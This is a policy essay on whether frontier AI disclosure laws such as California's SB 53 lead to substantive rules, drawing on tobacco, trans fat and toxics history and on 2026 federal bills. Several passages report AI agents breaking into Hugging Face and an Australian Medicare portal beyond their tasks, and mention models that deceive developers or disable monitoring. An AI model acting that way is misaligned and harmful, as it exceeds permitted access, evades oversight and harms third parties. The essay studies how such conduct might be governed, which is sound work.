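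Good evidence did not guarantee a lasting rule. In 1989, after ten years of work, the EPA banned most uses of asbestos, one of the best-documented industrial hazards. A federal appeals court overturned most of the ban in 1991, partly because the agency had not shown that it had chosen the least burdensome option, as the Toxic Substances Control Act required. Congress did not remove that requirement until 2016, 40 years after it passed the act.

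### Tobacco and fossil fuels

Tobacco and oil companies had no comparable duty to disclose what their scientists knew about the harm their products did. One tobacco executive wrote that "doubt is our product", and tobacco companies funded public statements that stressed uncertainty even though their own research confirmed that smoking was harmful.

Outside scientists found the link to lung cancer anyway, and the US Surgeon General confirmed it in 1964. From 1966, cigarette packs had to carry a warning that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". Bommasani and colleagues note that the companies had lobbied for this wording instead of a stronger warning, such as the skull and crossbones proposed in South Dakota. The federal law that required the warning also stopped states from requiring a different one on the pack. Congress banned cigarette advertising on television and radio from 1971,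 but it did not let the FDA regulate cigarettes themselves until 2009, 43 years after the first warning.

Tobacco companies' internal documents came out mainly through lawsuits. In a 1998 settlement with 52 state and territorial attorneys general, the four largest companies agreed to payments estimated at $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. A duty to disclose might have produced the same evidence decades earlier.

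In 1968 the American Petroleum Institute, the oil industry's trade association, received a report linking carbon dioxide to rising temperatures and melting ice caps. Scientists at what is now ExxonMobil later modelled global warming, with 63 to 83 percent accuracy according to Bommasani and colleagues, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. In 1980 an engineer warned an industry task force that climate change could "bring world economic growth to a halt". Six months later the institute published a booklet that played down the danger. The first federal limits on greenhouse gases from cars came in 2010, 42 years after the 1968 report.

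Bommasani and colleagues are more cautious than Casper and colleagues about comparing AI companies with these industries. They do not assume that AI companies have the same motives, and point out that many have published safety frameworks and called for transparency. Even without that assumption, the comparison shows how much a government can miss if it lets an industry choose which of its findings to publish. Publication may not be enough either, since tobacco companies still negotiated a weak warning after the Surgeon General's report was public.

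### What the successful cases had in common

Archon Fung, Mary Graham and David Weil compared eighteen disclosure policies in *Full Disclosure* (2007). They found that disclosure works when people use the information in decisions they already make, and when companies notice and respond. Los Angeles restaurants, for example, must post a hygiene grade in the window. Diners see it as they choose where to eat, and owners clean their kitchens because they notice customers leaving. Fung, Graham and Weil recommend metrics that people can compare, strong groups to represent the people who use the information, and close links between disclosure and other regulation.

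Omri Ben-Shahar and Carl Schneider are far more pessimistic in *More Than You Wanted to Know* (2014). They argue that most people do not read disclosures, would not understand many of them, and often do not want to make the decisions the disclosures are meant to improve. Legislators keep requiring them because they look cheap and provoke little opposition. When one fails, legislators usually require more disclosure instead of writing a rule that might have worked.

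Their argument about readers applies only weakly to frontier AI, since specialists can study a long safety report for everyone else. Their argument about legislators is harder to dismiss. It fits the American nanomaterial schemes almost perfectly, and SB 53 also passed partly because it required less of companies than SB 1047 would have.

Together with the cases, the two books suggest that four things help disclosure lead to binding rules: a standard measure, a cheap substitute for the harmful practice, a public body that already has power to act, and organised users of the data. Neither book is mainly about this question, however.

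| Case | Standard measure | Cheap substitute | Existing power to act | Organised users | Years from disclosure duty to substantive rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trans fat | Grams per serving | Yes, other oils | Strong | Yes | 9 |
| New York buildings | Energy per square foot | For some improvements | City council could legislate | Yes | 10; first caps after 15 |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Depended on the chemical | Existed, but little used | Yes | 4 |
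| Nanomaterials already on sale | None | Depended on the material | Weak | Some | No general rule |
| Frontier AI in the United States | None | For some safeguards | Very limited under the state laws | Yes | Not yet known |

All three cases where rules followed disclosure had a standard measure and organised users. The other two features are less consistent. Only the FDA had strong power and used it. The EPA had some power over toxic air pollutants for about twenty years but regulated only seven of them before Congress gave it deadlines. New York had no agency with power to cap emissions, but its city council could pass a law by a large majority.

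Frontier AI companies' disclosures have plenty of organised users. Watchdog groups and independent researchers read the documents closely, and the Midas Project challenged OpenAI within a day of a release. But these groups can use only what is public. Anyone could read the inventory's figures for a particular factory, whereas California keeps summaries of the risks from internal AI use confidential.

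Frontier AI has no common measure of danger comparable to grams of trans fat. Each company sets its own danger levels, and the computing threshold, though standard, does not measure danger. A rate of escapes per test run, like the one that can be calculated from Anthropic's log review, would come closer if companies ran similar tests. If a state wanted its disclosure law to lead to further action, a common measure would be one of the most useful things it could add.

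Substitutes are harder to find for AI capabilities. A biscuit maker can change the oil and still sell biscuits, but a model that can find and fix software vulnerabilities can usually help exploit them too. Customers pay for that skill, so companies can't simply replace it. Some precautions, such as properly isolating test environments or protecting model weights from theft, barely change the product. The past cases suggest that legislators will find it much easier to require these than to restrict what models can do.

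The EU's AI Office has powers closest to the FDA's, since the Commission can restrict a dangerous model under existing law. The American states' powers are closer to those the EPA had over nanomaterials already on sale. The state laws do avoid the worst trap of the 1976 chemicals law, because a developer must disclose even if no one has shown that its model is dangerous. But SB 53 gives no official the power to order a test that the developer has chosen not to run.

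These comparisons deserve only modest trust. There are few cases, and they are famous partly because of how they ended. Many other disclosure laws have probably led to nothing and never been studied. It is also easy to decide that a substitute was cheap once an industry has adopted it. Four yes-or-no features can combine in sixteen ways, so we cannot tell from a handful of cases which feature matters most. The three successes do rule out the claim that disclosure laws always become a ceiling on regulation.

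### Four to ten years

Adding each of the three gaps to January 2026, when SB 53 took effect, would put a substantive rule between 2030 and 2036. If companies then had as long to adapt as New York's building owners, the later date would become 2041. Winter and Bullock base their case for disclosure on the possibility that transformative AI will arrive within ten years, so a rule near the end of this range could come too late to govern it.

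Delay did harm even with trans fat. The FDA's central estimate was that removing the remaining oils would bring benefits averaging $7 billion a year, and its lowest estimate was more than $500 million. But the harm accumulated at a fairly steady rate, in a way that doctors understood, and the labels reduced it while the FDA deliberated. None of this is assured with frontier AI. OpenAI first rated a model "high" for cybersecurity risk in February 2026, and its agents broke into Hugging Face five months later, in July. The FDA took 19 months to turn its tentative decision on the oils into a final order.

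Bommasani and colleagues make a similar point about seat belts. Volvo introduced the modern three-point belt in 1959, and the American government required belts in new cars in 1968. The researchers think society has "just a fraction of the time" to settle the rules for AI.

AI legislators could move faster than their predecessors. Companies publish a report with each new frontier model, whereas the first national pollution totals appeared more than a year after the year they described. Legislators can also copy each other's work, as New York did with SB 53's definitions. But the shortest gap on record, the four years between the right-to-know law and the air toxics rules, began after the Bhopal disaster had killed thousands of people. Supporters of disclosure hope to get a rule at least as quickly without a disaster, but no legislature did so in these cases.

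## How federal preemption could make disclosure a ceiling

The federal law that put a mild warning on cigarette packs also barred states from requiring a harsher one on the packs. Disclosure laws for frontier AI could also hinder stronger rules, and the bills Congress considered in 2026 would determine how much states may add to those laws.

### How a first law can block a second

Preemption, the overriding of state law by federal law, is the most direct way to make disclosure a ceiling. Congress could copy SB 53 and forbid states to require more, which would make one state's experiment the limit for every state. But it could also copy the duties and leave states free to add to them. Even if Congress added nothing of its own, the copy would give the federal government reports that no law now entitles it to.

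Legislators may also feel that they have dealt with the matter. They can tell voters that they regulated AI, and companies can argue that everyone should see how the new law works before changing it. New York provides some evidence of this. In November 2025, Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) cited the version of the RAISE Act passed by New York's legislature as stronger than SB 53, because it required developers to have reasonable safeguards and to avoid releasing models that posed unreasonable catastrophic risks. The final version has no such rule and borrows SB 53's definitions. By supplying ready-made text, SB 53 probably made the bill easier to weaken, although industry lobbying might have weakened it anyway.

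Supporters of starting with disclosure reply that a first law builds expertise and gives legislators something to amend. Winter and Bullock argue that an agency that starts collecting information now will learn to analyse it and keep it secure, whereas one that starts in a crisis will make worse decisions. Illinois added yearly audits to the Californian model only ten months after Newsom signed SB 53. Both OpenAI and Newsom were asking for a stronger law within SB 53's first year, though only after a serious incident.

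A late date written into law can also weaken the case for an earlier one. The July 2025 draft of SB 53 required audits from 2030. Had it passed, anyone proposing audits for 2027 would have had to explain why California should change a date it had just chosen, and legislators elsewhere might have copied the 2030 date. However, the legislature can bring its date forward, and other states can choose their own. Illinois chose 2028, but California had dropped its audit clause by then, so nobody can tell whether a 2030 date in California would have led Illinois to choose a later one. Dropping the clause also removed a check that each company's framework was clear enough for auditors to tell whether the company was following it.

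A federal ban on state laws is the most serious of these dangers, because only Congress can lift it early. A late date is probably the least serious, since an ordinary vote can change it.

### Floors and ceilings

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state regulation. The federal minimum wage is a floor, so a state may set a higher one, and most have. The Airline Deregulation Act of 1978 works as a ceiling because it forbids states from regulating airlines' fares, routes and services, so a state cannot cap fares it thinks are too high.

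For AI, the effect of preemption depends largely on which subject Congress reserves for itself. Suppose a federal law required developers to publish safety frameworks and barred states from passing laws on transparency. California could no longer require a more detailed framework, but it could still require developers to isolate their test environments. If the law instead barred state laws on the development of AI models, California could do neither. Disclosure would then be the most that any American law required of developers until Congress acted again.

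### The 2025 moratorium

In 2025 Congress considered a budget bill that would have banned states from enforcing most laws regulating AI models, AI systems or automated decisions, except laws that made AI easier to build or use. This ban was to last ten years, and a later compromise cut that to five. The ban imposed no safety duties on developers and gave no agency the power to create them. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports that the Senate removed it from the bill by 99 votes to 1 in July 2025.

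The moratorium would have blocked even state disclosure requirements, since California probably could not have enforced SB 53, which Newsom signed less than three months later.

Winter and Bullock believe that the federal government should eventually have the main responsibility for frontier AI, and that it will almost certainly have to override some state laws. But Congress passes few laws and rarely revisits them, so a broad ban on state rules, such as the moratorium, would be hard to reverse, and Congress would be unlikely to follow it with substantial AI legislation of its own. They want Congress to decide how to handle a particular problem first and then override only the state laws that interfere with that decision. The decision could even be to deregulate, as it was with airlines. According to Winter and Bullock, Congress has always followed this order with emerging technologies, and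 the moratorium would have been the first exception.

They concede that a Congress that seldom legislates will struggle to respond to state laws one by one. They propose that Congress create federal transparency duties and override state ones in the same bill, as it usually does. An agency with authority to regulate AI could later override conflicting state laws by rule.

This is good advice, and it fits their general argument for keeping options open, but it works only if Congress limits preemption to the subjects the federal law covers. A bill that created transparency duties but overrode every state law on model development would block states from setting safety standards, even though Congress had made no decision about those standards.

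### The Great American AI Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a 269-page discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. Most of its frontier provisions come from the state laws: published frameworks, a report with each new model, incident reports within 15 days and protection for whistleblowers.

The draft's main addition was a licensed auditor, which it called an independent verification organization. Large developers would have had to hire one within a year and again every six months. The auditor would have checked whether a company followed its framework and whether its precautions were adequate. Illinois does not require its auditors to judge adequacy. The federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation could have ordered extra audits, for instance after a serious incident.

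The draft also changed what developers had to report. According to the Future of Privacy Forum, an event could count as a critical safety incident under the draft even if it harmed nobody, which would have closed the largest gap in SB 53. But the draft left out SB 53's clause on models that deceive their developers, the only clause that might have made the Hugging Face breach reportable in California.

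In return, states would have lost the power for three years to pass or enforce laws "specifically regulating the development" of an AI model. They could still have regulated how people sell and use AI. According to a document from Trahan's office quoted in Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), the draft would have preempted California's law on summaries of training data. The frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois would have been "federalized", with state attorneys general enforcing the federal version.

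The boundary between development and use is hard to draw. The Future of Privacy Forum expects that a law on how companies offer chatbots to the public would probably survive preemption, but a law requiring changes to a chatbot's training or testing might not.

The draft would have let the Secretary of Commerce write rules to implement it, including rules on which changes to a model are big enough to require a new report. It would have given agencies much less power to raise safety standards. According to *GAAIA Discussion Draft Section by Section*, from Rep. Lori Trahan's office, the federal center's AI security standards would have been voluntary.

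Brad Carson, ARI's president, told Roll Call that the draft turned the floor set by state laws into "a federal ceiling". On 16 June, 203 state legislators asked Congress to remove the preemption. They included 104 Democrats and 98 Republicans, according to Axios' *Trahan faces progressive pushback over federal AI regulation plan* (2026). The Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026) reported that industry and labour groups also objected.

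Carson was right about the states' powers, but the audits of adequacy went further than any state law. The time limit also mattered, because states would have regained their powers after three years without another vote in Congress. Still, three years is a long time in this field. A similar freeze starting the day Newsom signed SB 53 would have blocked both New York's final law and Illinois's.

### OpenAI's blueprint

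OpenAI's 2026 blueprint for a federal framework would also override state AI laws. It relies on certified outside assessors and on ways to measure the dangers of loss of control and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of better ones. Winter and Bullock had praised an earlier set of OpenAI proposals, which would give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation a larger role in testing models and setting standards.

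Neither the assessors nor the measurements exist yet. In a markup of the blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that the blueprint squeezes several years of work into single sentences. Congress can override state laws much faster than it can create a profession of AI assessors. If it overrides the laws first, there will be a period when nothing has replaced them.

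The blueprint is a plan for legislation, so the text Congress wrote would determine how long the states would lose their powers and how far an agency could tighten the rules. The plan proposes much more than disclosure, but in its first years it could deliver less than SB 53 does now.

### The FRONTIER Act

Obernolte, Trahan and four colleagues introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), a revised version of the frontier parts of their draft, on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI admitted that its models had broken into Hugging Face. The House sent the bill to two committees, and four of its six sponsors sit on one of them, Energy and Commerce (Restrepo, 2026, *The FRONTIER Act Explained*). It had not become law by early December. If Congress does not pass it before the session ends on 3 January 2027, it will lapse and its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

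The FRONTIER Act divides developers by revenue and spending on AI development. According to BillTrack50, large developers would publish frameworks and model reports and have an independent audit every year. Very large ones would also undergo continuing assessments by licensed verifiers. The bill text that Rep. Lori Trahan's office published defines an assessment as a review of whether a developer's framework, governance and precautions are adequate for "achieving acceptable levels of catastrophic risk mitigation". If a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, the Secretary of Commerce could order the company to suspend or restrict the model's development or release.

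A new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would write the detailed rules. *FRONTIER Act Section by Section* (2026), a summary from the same office, calls this power narrow, but it includes setting minimum requirements for safety frameworks, which no state official has the power to do. For example, a rule could require every covered company to state in its framework which biological-weapons test it uses and what result would stop a release. The Under Secretary could also adjust the thresholds that determine which companies and models the act covers.

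The summary defines a critical safety incident to include loss of control and unauthorised access to model weights, and does not mention injury. It also restores the clause on deception. Under that wording, OpenAI would very probably have had to report the Hugging Face breach.

The act omits the earlier draft's whistleblower protections. The essay *Congress moves at tech pace* points out that the act would let any member of the public report an incident confidentially. An employee could therefore warn the government, but the act would not stop the company from firing her for it.

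#### What the states would lose

*Congress moves at tech pace* reports that the sponsors' summary names SB 53, the RAISE Act and Illinois SB 315 among the laws the act would override. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* says the override covers new state laws on transparency, third-party audits and incident reporting by frontier developers. This is narrower than the June draft's override of all laws on model development. On this reading, a state could perhaps still forbid unreasonably dangerous releases, as SB 1047 would have done. But ARI's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* describes the clause as aimed at state laws on catastrophic risk and warns that courts may apply it more widely still. A court might well have to decide whether the act overrides a state ban on such releases.

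ARI also objects that the override would start immediately and never expire, while a market for independent verifiers would take years to develop. If the act became law on 1 March 2027, New York's reporting duties, then two months old, would end that day, and Illinois's audits, due in 2028, might never begin. The first rules on what frameworks must contain would be due 180 days after enactment, in late August, but federal agencies often need a year or more to finish a rule. A company that had a serious incident in April might have no working federal channel for reporting it.

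*The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* notes that a single line in the definitions section creates the office that is supposed to prevent this, although the office would have to set up every required rule and reporting mechanism within 180 days. Winter and Bullock themselves argue that governments need years to build expertise, which suggests that the office would miss some of those deadlines.

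Keeping each state duty in force until the matching federal one is working would be a small change, and it would remove most of this danger. In *What They're Saying*, a collection of reactions published by Trahan's office, the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute, which studies AI auditing, praised the bill and asked for something similar.

Bullock called the act "by far the best AI safety bill ever introduced, in any jurisdiction", though he wanted some flaws fixed. His praise is consistent with the essay, because the act pairs preemption with federal duties on the same subjects. The consumer group Public Knowledge, which had opposed the June draft, endorsed the new version after the sponsors narrowed the preemption, according to Capitol Releases.

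### The Senate and Anthropic drafts

Senators were working on a bill that would go further. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) summarises a Reuters report on talks between the Republicans John Thune and Ted Cruz and the Democrat Amy Klobuchar. Their draft included two substantive rules. The first was a duty of care, similar to the one SB 1047 would have imposed two years earlier, that would require developers of the most advanced models to design their products with the goal of preventing catastrophic risks. The second would let the government block the release of a model it judged unsafe, though the company could challenge the decision in federal court.

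The draft would override state AI laws too, but the senators had not published the text by mid-September, so the public could not see how many laws it would override or for how long. The senators were still discussing how much power the government should have, and disagreed about who should run the safety tests. Klobuchar wanted developers to work with government experts on testing.

The talks had stalled by the end of September. Cruz said the senators did not yet have an agreement (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). A committee vote would have to wait until the "lame duck" session, the weeks between the November election and the new Congress. No bill from the talks had become law by early December.

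Anthropic had been circulating its own bill in Congress, and Politico published the confidential text on 16 October. According to *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026), outside evaluators would examine models, but the evaluators would not need a licence. The government could block a model only by showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Safety advocates called this weaker than the main bill already before Congress. The draft would also override some state laws, and Anthropic promised to rewrite that part because the wording was "not precise enough".

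The company had moved somewhat away from its 2025 transparency framework, which relied on published documents. Its draft would give officials the power to stop a dangerous model, but they could seldom use it. They would have to prove in court that a catastrophe was imminent, probably with evidence that the developer holds. Under the Senate draft, the government could block the model first, and the company would have to go to court to release it. This difference matters a great deal when the evidence is incomplete.

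### Should SB 53 become the national rule?

ARI considers SB 53 a good first step for a state but "woefully inadequate" for the whole country. It says the law lacks systematic checks that companies keep their promises, standards for what they must promise, a way to keep the law up to date, and a power to respond to emergencies. Even Newsom said that the law "does a little, not enough."

The point about updating matters most for preemption, because it explains how the same text can be reasonable as state law and harmful as federal law. California's legislature passes hundreds of substantial bills a year. If the Department of Technology reports that SB 53's definitions are out of date, legislators can fix them in the next session. Congress can take years to change a law even when nearly everyone agrees on the change. A federal version would therefore need an agency with power to decide which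 developers the law covers, what their frameworks must include and which incidents they must report.

Supporters of one national rule have a reasonable case as well. In *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (2026), a release from Rep. Jay Obernolte's office, Trahan promised companies "a single, clear national standard", and the California Democrat Scott Peters warned of a fifty-state patchwork. A developer sells the same model everywhere, so a strict California rule would in practice bind it in Texas, whose voters had no say in the rule. Only the federal government can realistically develop the expertise to oversee these companies or combine their reports with classified intelligence.

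Winter and Bullock accept much of this but call worries about a burdensome patchwork "almost purely hypothetical". The current laws support their view. All three states use nearly the same definitions, and a company can meet the incident deadlines in all of them by reporting within 72 hours, or within 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. A real conflict would arise only if one state required something that another prohibited. The argument about Texas also works in reverse, since a catastrophe caused by a model developed under weak rules in one state could kill people in another.

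The argument from expertise is stronger. It supports giving a federal agency staff and powers, but it does not show that states should lose theirs. For example, federal officials could test models for biological risks while California required more detailed frameworks.

In August 2026 ARI published a plan, *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier*, that would set a federal floor. A regulator would write minimum standards for safety frameworks and update them regularly, and government examiners would test models and inspect companies from the start. Private verifiers could take over some of the checking once enough good ones existed, but only the government would judge whether a framework was adequate. Companies would report quarterly on how far they had automated their own AI research. In an emergency, senior officials could halt a model's development or use, but the order would lapse after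 72 hours unless the government asked a court within that time to extend it.

A company that met a federal duty would automatically satisfy a state duty covering the same conduct, as long as the federal duty was at least as protective. This would remove duplicate paperwork and leave no gap while the regulator writes its rules, and states could still demand more.

The plan has its own weaknesses. New standards could never allow a lower margin of safety than the previous ones, so a regulator that set the first margin too high would be stuck with it, which is the kind of path dependency that worries Ball. The scheme would also end after nine years unless Congress renewed it. That protects companies from an outdated law, but if Congress deadlocked, the standards would lapse and only state laws would remain.

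### Which proposals would stop at disclosure

These four proposals are specific enough to compare in detail:

| Proposal | Duties it adds | State powers it removes | For how long | Can an agency tighten the rules? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | None | Most regulation of AI | Ten years, later five | No |
| Great American AI Act draft | Disclosure; audits of compliance and adequacy | Laws specifically on model development | Three years | Partly; security standards voluntary |
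| FRONTIER Act | Disclosure; minimum framework requirements; audits and, for the largest developers, adequacy assessments | Frontier laws on transparency, audits and incident reports; perhaps more | No end date | Yes, within narrow limits |
| ARI's framework | Disclosure; binding standards; government examination | None above the federal floor | Ends after nine years unless renewed | Yes, but it cannot lower the margin of safety |

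None of the 2026 federal proposals simply adopts SB 53's requirements and bars states from going further. The June draft came closest. It would have had auditors judge whether precautions were adequate, but it gave them only voluntary security standards to use and would have barred states from setting binding ones for three years.

On paper, the FRONTIER Act goes beyond disclosure, because officials could set minimum requirements and stop a model in an emergency. In practice, its strictness would depend heavily on the first Under Secretary, who could require specific tests and thresholds or could meet the 180-day deadline with a rule that repeated SB 53's list of topics. If the rule were that weak, states could not respond by demanding better frameworks. ARI also points out that the company would still make the first decision about whether a risky model's benefits justified releasing it.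 An expiry date for the preemption would limit the damage from a weak rule, because states could act again without waiting for Congress.

The Senate draft would go further than the other congressional proposals because it combines a duty of care with a power to block releases. If Congress passed it in that form, American law would require more than disclosure even if the states lost all their powers over frontier AI. Anthropic's draft would also go beyond disclosure, but its emergency power is so narrow that companies might notice little difference in ordinary years.

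In Obernolte's release, Suhas Subramanyam, a Virginia Democrat who co-sponsored the FRONTIER Act, called it "only the first step." Supporters of SB 53 had said much the same about their law. California can go further in its next session, but if a federal law permanently preempted the states, only Congress or an agency it had already authorized could go further on the subjects the federal law covered.

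## Whether stronger rules followed by December 2026

By early December 2026, SB 53 had been in force for eleven months. In that time no American legislature appears to have passed a substantive safety rule for frontier developers. New York and Illinois enacted their own disclosure laws, and California set up a system for AI audits. The stronger measures that followed a summer of hacking incidents were still proposals, instructions to officials or voluntary promises.

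Eleven months is too short to show that disclosure won't lead to rules, since the fastest of the older cases took four years. The period does give some evidence about what prompts governments to act.

### The sequence of events

| Date in 2026 | Event | Legal status |
|---|---|---|
| January | SB 53 takes effect | Enacted law |
| 27 March | New York finalises the RAISE Act | Enacted law, in force from 2027 |
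| Early June | Federal order on finding software vulnerabilities with industry | Binds agencies; companies may join |
| July | Illinois enacts SB 315 | Enacted law, audits from 2028 |
| 21 July | OpenAI announces that its models broke into Hugging Face; Anthropic and Meta soon disclose similar incidents | Voluntary disclosure |
| 10 August | California legislators hold a hearing | No decision |
| 21 August | OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 | Proposal |
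| 18 September | Governor Newsom orders agencies to develop AI safety regulations | Binds agencies, not companies |
| By 24 September | Australia reveals that an OpenAI agent breached a Medicare portal | Disclosure by the victim |
| 29 September | Six companies sign the White House Accord | Voluntary promise |
| By 30 September | California enacts two laws on AI auditing | Enacted law |
| 10 November | Australia announces a planned AI safety regulator | Proposal |
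| November | Newsom proposes safety standards and third-party oversight | Proposal |
| 3 December | The White House publishes deadlines for the Accord | Voluntary promise |

Most enacted frontier AI law came before the public knew about the summer's incidents. The Illinois legislature probably passed SB 315 before then too, since it normally finishes its spring session by the end of May.

California's two audit laws, SB 813 and AB 1405, are the main exception. WilmerHale's *California Finalizes Next Wave of State AI and Privacy Regulation* (2026) says they create a state-recognised framework for AI audits, as Connecticut and Virginia had already done. The law firm says only that outside audits "may become" more important to compliance, which suggests the laws do not themselves require a frontier developer to hire an auditor. Newsom was still proposing third-party oversight in November.

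The same session produced substantive rules on other uses of AI. SB 947, which the state's labour federation sponsored, stops employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline or dismiss workers. SB 1119 requires child-safety audits of companion chatbots and lets harmed children sue. California can evidently write binding AI rules when a bill has obvious beneficiaries and organised support. Rules on catastrophic risk also have committed campaigners behind them, but so far there are few identifiable victims.

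Newsom's September order could lead to stronger rules. Kuang (2026) reported in *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* that Newsom had told state agencies to develop safety regulations, two years after vetoing SB 1047. But an agency can regulate companies only where a statute allows it, and SB 53 gives no agency the power to set safety standards for models.

### OpenAI's request to California

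OpenAI said SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards", according to *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws* (Chen, 2026). It published this request exactly a month after admitting that its models had attacked Hugging Face. No other major AI company had yet asked for changes to the law.

The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that OpenAI wanted California's AI law to cover models still in training or evaluation, and to make developers monitor them for potential serious incidents. OpenAI defined these as conduct that could get past another organisation's security controls and compromise that organisation's confidential information. It also wanted stronger cybersecurity throughout development, so that models could not get round a company's internal controls.

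This would fix the most obvious fault in SB 53, because conduct could count even if it injured nobody. The attack on Hugging Face would clearly qualify. But the definition requires a threat to an outside organisation, so it would exclude a model that switched off its developer's monitoring and attacked no one else, even though that is one of the warnings a legislator would most want.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047 in 2024, arguing that Congress should handle the matter. According to PYMNTS's *California Senator Responds to OpenAI Opposition to AI Bill*, Senator Wiener agreed that this would be ideal but said Congress had not acted and probably would not. In August 2025, while SB 53 was before the legislature, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer wrote to Newsom asking California to accept compliance with federal and international frameworks as compliance with state law (Lehane, 2025, *Recognition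 of International and Federal AI Safety Frameworks for State Law Compliance*). OpenAI supported SB 53 only after Newsom signed it, and later backed the stronger laws in New York and Illinois.

OpenAI has changed its mind about state laws, but it has always wanted one national standard. It now calls its approach "reverse federalism", in which states adopt compatible rules that eventually become the national ones. Lehane also wants a federal law with mandatory safety standards and a mechanism for pausing development, and he hoped for one in early 2027.

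The Next Web reports that Nathan Calvin, now general counsel of the policy group Encode AI, found OpenAI's line about supporting SB 53 "a little funny" given the company's behavior at the time, but welcomed the specific request. He wrote on X that policymakers still found it strange that a model could be dangerous before its release, and that it helped to have OpenAI say that it could. He was less impressed by "reverse federalism", which seemed to him "kinda like normal federalism". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, in which OpenAI advertises how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then takes credit for slowing them down.

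Legislators had only ten days to respond to the request before the session ended on 31 August. Neither Newsom's office nor Wiener's answered Politico's questions about the request, and no amendment to SB 53 appears to have passed. A spokesperson for Newsom later told Mission Local that the law "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs", but the next chance to update it will come in 2027.

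### The White House Accord

On 29 September, President Trump published the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed by Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. The accord uses "super intelligence" to mean simply AI, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #83*. The companies made voluntary commitments to internal controls, audits and board oversight, according to Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves."

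The Accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force in December. The White House then published five commitments, listed in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). By 31 December 2026, each company is to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor, and announce a timetable for technical safety controls. By 31 January 2027, it is to have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim" to convene an independent board committee that will review compliance.

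The five commitments are not legally binding, so a company that misses a date breaks only a public promise. Each company also writes its own minimum standards. Stan points out that the auditors have no date by which to finish. A company could hire one on 31 December, give it nothing to examine for six months and still have met the deadline. The commitments do not require anyone to publish the auditors' findings, so legislators may learn nothing from the audits.

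They could still have some practical value. Illinois will require audits from 2028, and auditors who start work a year earlier will have had time to develop their methods. If a company also wrote its new controls into the safety framework it publishes under SB 53, California's attorney general could enforce them until the company changed the framework. The administration was considering whether to give the Accord legal force, according to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, but had not done so by early December.

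### The Australian Medicare breach

The Australian government has gone furthest in planning binding rules after an incident. On 19 June, an OpenAI agent was researching medical spending for a task the company had given it. The agent was for internal use and lacked a public model's usual safeguards. After failing to get unpublished data from one government body, it broke into a statistics portal for Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, and copied public and non-public files. OpenAI said it had found no evidence that the agent reached patients' records.

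Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reconstructs what followed from almost 100 pages of emails and text messages that a minister released to parliament. The Prime Minister's office did not hear of the breach for three months, and the delay had three parts:

- **Up to 54 days before OpenAI noticed.** Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August, after searching back through billions of test and training runs.
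- **At least 29 days before OpenAI told anyone in Australia.** On 10 September it emailed an address that the agency running Medicare keeps for tip-offs from the public. Staff first looked at the message about 36 hours later.
- **Nine days inside the government.** The agency had to confirm the weakness, and the news then had to travel upwards.

A 72-hour deadline like New York's, counted from 12 August, would have brought the warning forward by nearly four weeks. It would not have shortened the weeks OpenAI took to notice the breach, or the nine days after its email arrived.

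OpenAI asked California for a legal duty to monitor models for such breaches nine days after its own security team had recorded one, and twenty days before it told the Australians. The staff who wrote the request may not have known about the breach. The episode is still a good argument for a legal deadline, because a company that sincerely favours disclosure can be slow to disclose a particular incident.

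The government had made the breach public by 24 September, when Coker (2026) reported it in *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*. It also ordered a review. The *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident*, from the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C), found both the timing and the method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate. It recommended that Australia consider mandatory reporting with fixed deadlines for misaligned behaviour as well as cyber incidents.

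The review also criticised the government, whose procedures worked for attacks by malicious hackers but not for a break-in by an AI agent doing a research task. Officials were unsure whether this was a new kind of incident, so they were slow to consider what it meant for policy. With a reporting duty, the email would have arrived sooner, but the recipients would still have had to recognise its importance.

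On 10 November, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese announced compulsory safeguards for AI companies operating in Australia, according to The Straits Times' *Australia to adopt ‘mandatory’ AI safeguards* (2026). Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that a new regulator could penalise companies that broke safety obligations, refused independent checks of their models or failed to report incidents quickly. The government accepted all 18 of the review's recommendations. One was to consider new criminal offences, possibly including a company's failure to take reasonable steps to stop its model from causing harm.

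These plans go well beyond disclosure, but none is law yet. The government expects to introduce legislation in 2027. The Australian Computer Society, which represents technology workers, asked where the government would find people able to test the models.

### How the information came out

Singer, Ziosi and colleagues describe SB 53 as a way to generate evidence for later policies. Very little of the evidence that governments reacted to in 2026 came from SB 53 or any other disclosure law.

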